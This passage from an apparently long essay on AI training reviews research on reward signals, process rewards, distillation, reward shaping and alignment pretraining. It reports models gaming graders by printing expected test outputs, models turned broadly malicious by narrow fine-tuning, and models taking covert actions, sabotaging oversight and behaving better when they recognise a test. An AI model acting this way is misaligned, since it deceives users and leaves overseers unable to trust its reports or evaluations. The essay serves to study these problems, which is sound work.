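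Longer tasks make the feedback even sparser. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord considers software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. He guesses that a model might write a million tokens in one attempt, so a pass-or-fail reward would supply less than one bit of information per million tokens.

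These calculations seem to imply that reinforcement learning should hardly work, yet it can improve a language model noticeably in as few as ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation. Most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any particular task, whereas every bit of a reward is about success at the task. A few bits are enough because pretraining has already made the model nearly able to do the task. The essay also notes that training a model on its own successful answers, with a loss on every token, works less well than policy gradients, even though the feedback is far denser.

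This is a good reason not to judge feedback by volume alone. But the essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, and the question here is whether developers can write one. The reward depends only on what the grader checks. Suppose one system writes a working program and another detects the tests and prints the expected outputs. Both pass, so developers can't tell from the result which one they have, however quickly it learned to pass.

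### Scoring each step

The obvious remedy is to score the intermediate steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each one wrong. Marking every step supplies up to 10 × 0.47 = 4.7 bits, compared with 0.93 bits from a single mark for whether all ten are right. The extra information comes from whoever marks the steps, usually a person or a model trained on people's marks.

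Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome rewards with process rewards in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). On grade-school maths problems, the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers. To get correct reasoning, however, the researchers found they needed marks for steps, or a learned grader that imitated such marks. Among correctly answered problems, their best results reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from a previous best of 14.0 percent. An outcome reward can't penalise a right answer reached by bad reasoning, which is a small example of the proxy problem.

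Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers trained a process reward model to predict the labels. They then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to choose one. It chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers.

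This was good evidence that step labels make a better judge. But the judge only chose among solutions from a fixed model, and training a model against a judge is a harder test. A faulty judge selecting from 1,860 ordinary solutions can at worst pick the worst one, but a model trained on that judge's scores for thousands of updates can learn to write things that no ordinary solution contains.

### A teacher for every token

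Another model can supply feedback at a finer scale. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes an answer and a stronger "teacher" model reads it. For each token the student wrote, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write the same token at that point. The reward for the token is

log *p*_teacher(token) − log *p*_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 40 percent and the teacher gives it 2 percent, the reward is ln(0.02/0.40) ≈ −3.0. If the teacher gives it 50 percent, the reward is about +0.2. The student's average reward is highest when its probabilities match the teacher's. The student also receives guidance on its own mistakes, which it would not get by copying the teacher's answers.

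Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites results that the developers of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, reported for a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0 to 67.6 percent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. In its own test of on-policy distillation, Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model's score from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 updates.

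These comparisons don't count the teacher's own training. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The teacher's token scores conveyed the solution quickly, but only after a slow search with sparse rewards had found it. The method can't be the only source of feedback for the most capable model, which has no stronger teacher.

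Thinking Machines Lab describes this reward as "unhackable" in the sense that a student can earn a good score only by doing what the teacher would probably do. This is an advantage over a learned reward model, which may give high scores to nonsense. It also means that a teacher that flatters users will efficiently train its student to do the same. Distillation narrows the inner gap between the teacher's behaviour and the student's, but doesn't change the outer gap between the teacher's behaviour and the developers' intentions.

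The token scores also track correctness less closely than they first appear to. In one example, the student was given a trick question about how many whole ice cubes are in a hot frying pan, treated it as ordinary arithmetic, and got it wrong. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that opened misleading lines of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding reasoning. The penalties were useful in this case, but more generally, when a text is already going wrong, the teacher may rate each further word as likely.

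Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when dense, per-token supervision helps and when it does harm.

### Turning written feedback into token scores

Many tasks return written feedback as well as a score. A failed program may come with an error message, and a reviewer may explain what is wrong with an essay. Ordinary policy gradients ignore this text and use only the score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the text, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization.

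1. The model writes a program, and the program fails with a message that line 12 reads past the end of a list.
2. A copy of the model receives the original task together with the error message.
3. At every position in the failed program, the copy computes its probabilities for the next token. It might now give 5 percent to the faulty comparison sign in the loop, where the model without the message gave 60 percent.
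4. Training moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. Here that means making the faulty sign much less likely and leaving most of the program alone.

The new information comes from the compiler or reviewer, and the model uses its own understanding to trace that information to particular tokens. Hübotter and colleagues report that the method beat the baselines they tested even in settings that return only a score, where they used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones.

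*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related approach in which a model answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the model more likely to give the improved second answer on its first try, without the critique.

An early decision, such as which algorithm to use, may look reasonable when the model makes it but cause a failure 2,000 tokens later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) finds that updates which consider each token separately can fail to give such decisions their share of the credit or blame. It adds a term for how a token affects what comes after it. Thinking Machines Lab considered only the immediate token in its distillation experiments and found no practical benefit from looking further ahead, so how much this matters probably depends on the task.

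Written feedback could distinguish the intended goal from a proxy better than a score can. For example, a reviewer could write "You passed the tests by printing the expected outputs," which a pass-or-fail reward can't convey. But the reviewer has to notice the problem first. An automatic error message describes only how the program failed its tests, so it makes the model better at passing them.

### How extra rewards create new proxies

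Every intermediate reward depends on a decision about what counts as progress, and that decision can be wrong even when the final reward is right. In a classic example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because a reward at the goal alone came too rarely to learn from, they also rewarded the agent whenever it moved closer. It learned to ride in circles near the start, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that approached the goal and not penalized for the part that led away.

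Language models face the same incentive. If a grader gives a point for every correct step in a proof, a clear five-step proof earns 5 points, and adding 45 correct but pointless steps raises the score to 50.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which extra rewards are safe in this respect. Let *s* be the agent's current situation and *s*′ the next one. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

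*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ, a number up to 1, is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Adding *F* to the original reward never changes which policy is best.

The proof is short. A reward at step *t* counts γᵗ times as much as one at the start, so the extra rewards over a whole episode add up to

Σ γᵗ × (γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)) = −Φ(*s*₀)

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel except the first. (The potential at the end of an episode has to be zero.) Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potentials along one route are 1, 2, 4 and finally 0. The extra rewards are 0.8, 1.6 and −4, and their discounted sum is 0.8 + 1.44 − 3.24 = −1. A route that goes straight from 1 to the end also gets −1. The agent's choices have no effect on the total.

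For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With no discounting, the agent then loses as much by riding away as it gains by riding closer, so a full circle earns nothing. For the proof, the potential could be the estimated chance of completing it from the current point. A remark that leaves this chance at 30 percent earns 0, and a step that raises it to 60 percent earns 0.3. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy, since the theorem holds for any fixed Φ. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that can't be written in this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

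The theorem implies that safe shaping also preserves the original reward's flaws. If printing the expected outputs was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards. Policies that earned the same total still tie, so safe shaping can't give the intended goal a higher total than a proxy that tied with it. Shaping can still affect which of the two a model learns, because the theorem covers which policies are best, not the order in which training finds them. An intermediate reward can reliably favour the intended goal only if it adds information about that goal, and then it can also add mistakes.

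Hunger and pain are natural selection's version of intermediate rewards, since they arrive long before any effect on the number of descendants. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, which shows how useful these early signals are. Hunger also resembles a safe shaping reward in that the unpleasantness of going without food partly cancels the pleasure of eating, and few people starve themselves to enjoy food more.

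But the body doesn't take back the pleasure of eating when the food turns out to have no nutritional value. Sucralose gives the reward of sweetness with no later penalty for the missing calories, much as the bicycle agent was rewarded for approaching the goal and never penalized for riding away. A painkiller removes the penalty of pain without repairing the injury.

### DeepSeek's objections to process rewards

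*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among the methods that DeepSeek tried without success, and gives three reasons. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, when a learned model scores the steps, the model being trained exploits the scorer's errors, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, which is close to how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

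Later work has weakened the objection about steps. Distillation scores tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and the Qwen results suggest large efficiency gains. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that process supervision is generally difficult to train with, but concludes that dense rewards could make learning about ten times more efficient. The objection about judgement has weakened less. On-policy distillation works when a good teacher exists, and self-distillation depends on the model understanding its feedback, so neither provides a reliable judge for work that no available model can assess.

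Outcome rewards can also be exploited. DeepSeek reduced this problem by using rules to check answers in maths and code, but a rule can also miss what the developers care about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds that safety researchers designed so that the reward differed from the intended behaviour. Further reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures, because they were competent enough to settle early on a high-reward strategy and never discovered the safe one. The paper suggests that better credit assignment may not solve this by itself. That seems right, because the strategy they settled on does earn the reward, and assigning credit accurately to each token would only identify more precisely how it does so.

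### Searching by mutation, with only one score

*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, by Xin Qiu and colleagues, claims that a mutation search exploits flawed rewards less than reinforcement learning does, even though the search gives each of 30 randomly altered copies of a network only an overall score. If sparse, selection-like feedback were the main source of proxies, the search should exploit flawed rewards more.

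The claim about reward hacking comes from one experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers, rewarding brevity but not correctness. With GRPO, they varied the penalty for departing from the original model's predictions and ran each setting four times. The model sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols instead of words when the penalty was zero or very small, but not when it was larger. The mutation search used no penalty and earned similar rewards without producing such symbols.

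The researchers propose two explanations. First, GRPO samples each token at random, so it may happen to produce a meaningless symbol that scores well and then reinforce it. In the mutation search, every altered network writes its most probable answer, so a rare symbol appears only if an alteration makes it the most probable choice. Second, the mutation search rewards the average performance of many nearby networks, so a trick that works for only one of them adds little. The researchers acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for their broader theory of why the two methods behave differently.

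One model and one artificial reward are limited evidence for a general claim. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers implemented GRPO. On Countdown, a number puzzle, their smallest Qwen model scored at most 0.5 percent with one version of GRPO and 13.0 percent with another, compared with 14.4 percent for the mutation search.

An independent test strengthens this concern. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same mutation code with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, using a Llama model with a billion parameters, the mutation search scored 15.2 percent, close to the 16.8 percent in the original study. But GRPO scored 37.6 percent, compared with at most 14.9 percent in the original study. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by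 a few percentage points.

Abdi and colleagues also found that the mutation search damaged abilities it wasn't training. As the search continued to train a Qwen model on Countdown, the model's score on a test of common sense fell by about 10 percent from its best level, while the score of the model trained with GRPO stayed stable. After 500 updates, the mutation search had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

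Other results are more favourable to mutation search. Sarkar and colleagues used a different version, with 2,048 altered copies, and matched reinforcement learning on maths problems. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks, and 300 rounds of mutation search gave the highest accuracy on all of them. When they used mutation search to train on the tasks one after another, with 100 rounds for each, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent. With GRPO it rose slightly, to 78.3 percent. But on a test of following instructions, mutation search raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

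Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in a large network have little effect on the task, so the scores don't correct movement along them, and it accumulates. This matters for the claim about reward hacking because Qiu and colleagues took the small change in their model's predictions as a sign that mutation search finds better-behaved solutions. Hoy and colleagues also saw slightly less change than with GRPO on a single task. Over a sequence of tasks, they saw more change on the tasks the model wasn't currently learning, though this varied a lot between runs.

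These follow-up studies are about accuracy and forgetting, so the claim of less reward hacking still rests mainly on the test with short answers. Other work gives some support to the general idea that the training method matters, and not just the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes hacking partly to updates that drift in directions that raise the reward without improving performance on the task. Its method first trains for a few steps on trusted examples, then keeps reinforcement learning close to the directions in which those steps moved the parameters. This substantially delayed reward hacking.

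The short-answer experiment counts against the simple view that sparse feedback produces proxies and dense feedback prevents them, because the mutation search avoided meaningless symbols without any token-level credit. But the reward favoured those symbols whichever method the researchers used. The mutation search avoided them either because it didn't find them or because they didn't survive averaging, and a longer or larger search might not avoid them.

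## Human concepts learned from text before goals are trained

Natural selection had no concept of fitness to work with, but post-training changes a network already trained on a great deal of text about honesty, harm and helpfulness. Post-training may only need to make an existing concept guide the network's behavior. Simplicia relies on this idea in *The Standard Analogy*. She sees little danger in using some reinforcement learning to steer a model that got most of its abilities from pretraining, by copying the steps people take to solve problems. She would worry much more if the abilities themselves came from reinforcement learning.

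The argument has three steps.

1. Pretraining gives the network a representation of what the developers have in mind, such as honesty.
2. Post-training can connect that representation to the network's choices.
3. The connection holds in situations that post-training didn't cover.

As the example of grandchildren showed, having the right concept guarantees little by itself.

### Why an existing concept needs few examples

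Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on a smaller set of examples. A model with two parameters shows why it can work quickly. Let *u* be how strongly the network detects that an answer is honest, and *v* how much this detection raises the answer's score, so that an honest answer scores *u* × *v*. If training moves that score towards 1, each update makes these changes:

change in *v* = η × (1 − *uv*) × *u*

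change in *u* = η × (1 − *uv*) × *v*

A network that recognises honesty but doesn't act on it starts with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. With a step size η of 0.1, the first update raises *v* by 0.1, and the score passes 0.9 after 15 updates. A network with almost no concept of honesty starts with *u* and *v* both at 0.01. The first update then raises *v* by only 0.001, and the score takes 59 updates to pass 0.9. The difference should be much larger in a real network, where a detector for honesty is made up of many parameters that have to work together.

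*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) splits the internal activity of OpenAI's model GPT-4o into 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to ideas that people can recognise. Identifying one of these features takes log₂ 2,100,000, or about 21 bits of information. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, so a few dozen informative attempts could in principle be enough.

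This helps answer a pessimistic argument in *The Standard Analogy*, where Doomimir supposes that a good future requires 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals. A random choice would achieve that about once in 10³⁰ tries. A learner that can choose from 2.1 million ready-made concepts can specify 100 bits in five choices. The comparison is loose and assumes that the right concepts are among the 2.1 million.

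Text that teaches a model about honesty also teaches it about flattery, the kinds of answer that raters like, and machines that turn on their makers. Training can connect the model's behaviour to any of these wrong concepts as quickly as to honesty.

### Wentworth's case for alignment by default

In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth asked whether AI could turn out well if researchers kept using whatever worked. He points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about its trees, but no part of it stands for "tree". Neural networks that learn to predict things often do have such a part, which can be a single neuron or a direction in their internal activity.

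Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that remains relevant far away. The presence of a tree predictably affects distant things, while the exact position of a molecule in its trunk does not, so the summary is useful to a predictor with limited capacity. Trees are a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them haphazardly, so the messy origin of human values doesn't rule out their being one too. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

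Developers would then train the system on data about what people want. Such data is always a proxy, because it comes from some process of asking or observing people. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the system to work out the details of that process, in which case the system could score well by using the representation of human values it already has. The data must still be good enough to identify those values, and he says that data meeting both conditions may not exist. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent if the representation exists, about 10 percent overall, and perhaps half that in the long run.

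The earlier example of raters who prefer pleasing answers gives an idea of how wide the window might be. In that example, one training example in a thousand was a disputed case, and every ten disputed cases shifted the odds towards pleasing by a factor of 2.25. Suppose pretraining gives the learner starting odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of helping. The odds would be even after about 85 disputed cases, the number expected in a dataset of 85,000 examples. After that, more data would favour the wrong goal, because the head start from pretraining is fixed while evidence from the biased signal keeps accumulating.

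A related objection is that optimists should compare how easy the intended concept is to specify with how easy its rivals are, rather than look at the intended concept alone. Suppose a crude network needs 10,000 bits to specify "what helps the user" and 10,001 bits for "what the rater will approve of", while a large pretrained network needs 20 and 18. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, the intended goal has gone from twice as likely as its rival to a quarter as likely, even though its description is now 500 times shorter. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the example shows why a better grasp of human concepts doesn't automatically make training more likely to find the intended goal.

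Wentworth most expected developers to fail by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seemed to behave well, which selects for appearing to behave well. His essay is probably best read as explaining how pretrained concepts could help, with odds that already reflect most of the objections.

### What GPT-4 changed

Three years later, language models could answer ethical questions sensibly, and Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more optimistic. He distinguished between an AI that understands human values, an AI that people can use to judge which outcomes are good, and an AI that cares about human values. The institute called building the second kind of AI the value identification problem, and Barnett says its staff often described it as hard.

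Barnett cites two of the institute's illustrations. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 usually does what its users mean, and Barnett thinks its judgements of good and bad outcomes approach those of an average person. He concludes that value identification is easier than the institute suggested, but says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

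The pessimists reply that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values. They never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of, since that is a fact about the world. The complexity of human values matters, they say, because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and a good predictive model doesn't put it there. One critic added that a program could also find out what is good by dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can judge every step of a plan, and the same network could both judge and choose the action.

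Barnett seems right about the narrower question. People cannot write down a formula for a good outcome, but they can now ask a model to judge outcomes and use its answers as a training signal. That could narrow the outer gap considerably, but it won't close the gap, because a network trained against a learned grader may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as DeepSeek observed with graders that scored reasoning steps. GPT-4's answers are much weaker evidence about the inner gap, because a model can accurately describe what people value while something else determines its actions.

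An AI's concepts may also match ours less well than its answers suggest. Some pessimists expect its concepts to resemble ours for things like electrons and to differ more for ideas that involve the AI itself. "Easy to understand" is one such idea, since what is easy for a network may not be easy for a person. Honesty could be one of the harder cases because it involves what the speaker believes.

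### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the difference between predicting and caring in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another online supplement to their book. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't need to get drunk to do this, and being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might confuse one drunk with another. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober.

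One objection is that people often predict anger by feeling some of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works because human brains are alike, so people can use their own brains as models of someone else's. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain and has to learn to predict very different people from scratch. They think a company could train a model to express noble sentiments well enough to make them cry, but that "it wouldn't be real".

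The actress analogy is persuasive as an account of pretraining. Being able to continue a saint's diary or a murderer's confession does not make a network a saint or a murderer. The analogy is less helpful for a finished assistant. An actress has her own wishes before she takes on a role, and they explain what she does when the play ends, but the analogy provides no evidence that a text predictor has any such wishes. Post-training also rewards one character's conduct across many situations, rather than predictions about many people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that further arguments are needed to show that this makes the inner actress resemble the role. That is fair, but the claim that she keeps different goals also needs arguments.

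It is also hard to say what would show that a model "only predicts" kindness. For safety, it matters more whether kindness still determines what the model does in new situations. Researchers can test this by training a model in one narrow area and seeing what changes elsewhere.

### Insecure code and the villain

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers containing security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and argued for enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding version of Qwen. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but framed as educational.

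The educational version serves as a control. Both sets of training examples contained insecure code, so learning to write such code can't be the whole explanation. The sets differed in the kind of assistant that would give these answers. Handing a customer flawed code without a warning is careless or malicious, but writing it for a lesson is part of the job. The network seems to have learned something about the character behind the answers as well as the code.

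Wang and colleagues tested this further with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and then asked it 44 unrelated questions likely to bring out bad behaviour. In all eight subjects, training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user wanted to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

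Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. The misalignment therefore can't be fully explained by fine-tuning wearing away a model's safety training.

To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text and looked for features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. They then tested the leading 1,000 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's pattern in the network's activity while it writes. Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced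 misalignment in the fine-tuned models. (A persona is a type of character whose behaviour a model has picked up from text, as OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains.)

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing representation, which then affects behaviour far outside the training examples. Such changes can require little information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned in several subjects when a grader that returned only a number rewarded it for inaccurate answers. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed its misalignment.

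Misalignment seems to involve a weaker assistant as well as a stronger villain. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at features that had become less active in misaligned models. Reactivating some of them realigned the models, but suppressing the same features in the original model often had only a limited effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four smaller open models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. These models gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent for models trained on good advice. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62 percent without any harmful fine-tuning.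 Only about a fifth of the features that looked promising had such an effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on human-written data rarely had a broad effect. The stories may explain why a network can represent a villain, but the villain also has to be connected to the role of assistant. Answers written in the assistant's voice apparently make that connection much better than stories about someone else.

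These experiments give developers some encouragement, because if narrow bad examples can strengthen a general disposition to cause harm, narrow good examples may be able to strengthen a general disposition to help. The 200 harmless examples fit this idea. But a helpful disposition that is easy to strengthen may also be easy to undo, since the models in these experiments were mostly well-behaved assistants before a few thousand examples changed them. Developers could also check every answer in a coding dataset for its effect on coding and still not foresee how training on the dataset would change the model's advice about money.

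The same mechanism may not apply to every fault. When Wang and colleagues trained models that exploited flaws in real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### Changing what the text says about AI

If networks learn their characters from text, developers could try to supply better characters. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems that deceive or overthrow people, and a model that learns it is an AI assistant might behave like the AIs in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text.

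The researchers trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI and unfriendly depictions of other intelligent non-humans. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI always chose well in one model's documents and always chose badly in the other's.

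The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like the ones they described. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

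| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results are more convincing than the article results. For each article question, the model had read an average of 2,815 documents about an AI choosing well in a similar situation, so its improvement on those questions could be partly recall. Recall of those documents can't explain the fall from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions, although these had the same format as the article questions and similar themes.

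The evidence that ordinary text makes models hostile is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so a rate of 45 percent could mean that the model had little preference. Adding bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones or filtering. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas filtered text contains almost nothing about such choices.

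The effect survived post-training, in which all the models were trained on the same example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Most of the benefit remained when the good documents were added only in a final stage, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were present throughout. The added text lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

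Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. If so, a concept of hostile machines can be useful as well as hazardous, because training can use it to identify what to suppress.

These experiments measured which of two short answers a small model selects. The researchers did not repeat the pretraining to see how much the results vary by chance, and they did not test the long reinforcement learning that developers now use for the most capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that the actress had learned a nicer part, since the questions were designed to measure a model's predictions of how an AI assistant will act. The results do show that the part she learns first affects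 how she plays the assistant later.

Tice and colleagues also found that training a model on text about well-behaved AI did not protect it against emergent misalignment. The model had learned a better concept of how an AI assistant should behave, but narrow training on harmful examples could still change its behaviour broadly.

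## Intentions written in words

Developers can also state their intentions in words. Anthropic and OpenAI each train their models using a published document that describes how the models should behave. Natural selection had nothing similar. But gradient descent can only reduce a loss or raise a reward, so a written rule changes a network's parameters only after developers have turned it into training data or a score.

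### Four ways to train with a written rule

Suppose the rule is "Do not edit the tests to make a program pass." Developers can use it in four ways, and each can lose or distort the rule.

1. *Text to learn.* The network learns to predict documents that discuss the rule. It can get better at this without changing how it writes programs.
2. *Instructions to a grader.* A grader reads the rule and the model's work and returns a score, and only the score affects the model. If the grader overlooks an edited test, training rewards the edit, however clear the rule was.
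3. *Reasoning to imitate.* A model with the rule in its prompt explains how the rule applies and then answers. Developers remove the rule and train the network on the explanation and the answer. The network may learn to discuss the rule before acting, but later use the discussion to argue that the rule doesn't apply.
4. *Context for a reward.* Developers add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Editing the tests is fine here", while training rewards the edit. The network learns the edit as a response to that prompt, and it may edit tests again when another prompt looks similar.

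### From principles to constitutions

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. A model wrote answers, criticised them against a written principle and revised them, and researchers trained the model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, for example the least racist or sexist response (Nolan, 2026). The researchers used these choices to train a grader, which supplied rewards. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the principles as a static collection from authoritative sources, and the AI judge as directed by researchers. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the rewards did not convey most of a principle's wording to the model.

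OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) taught the model more of the text of its safety specification. Researchers showed a model the relevant part of the specification, asked it to reason about how that part applied to a request, and used a judge model to select good results. They then trained the model on the selected reasoning and answers without the specification in the prompt, so it had to recall the rules. Afterward, they used reinforcement learning with a judge that had access to the specification.

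In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used this method to train models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) cite the study in *It's Just a Small Weapon* as evidence that the effect of such training weakens only slightly when developers go on to train a model's capabilities.

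The models often recognised the tests, which makes the study harder to interpret. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 percent of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8 percent. If training raises recognition to 90 percent, they will measure 1 percent, even though the model still acts covertly in 10 percent of the situations it believes are real.

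Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic now thinks that models will judge new situations well only if they understand why it wants certain behaviour, though it grants that specific rules can make their actions more predictable. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to work out any rule that Anthropic might write. The constitution still includes some absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic tries to explain those too, and hopes that Claude will agree with the reasons.

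Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* lists four kinds of this data: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The constitution is therefore both something new models learn and a basis for grading answers.

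OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec combines background values with explicit rules, and OpenAI uses it in training, evaluation and governance. The company revises individual parts as it learns from how people use its models.

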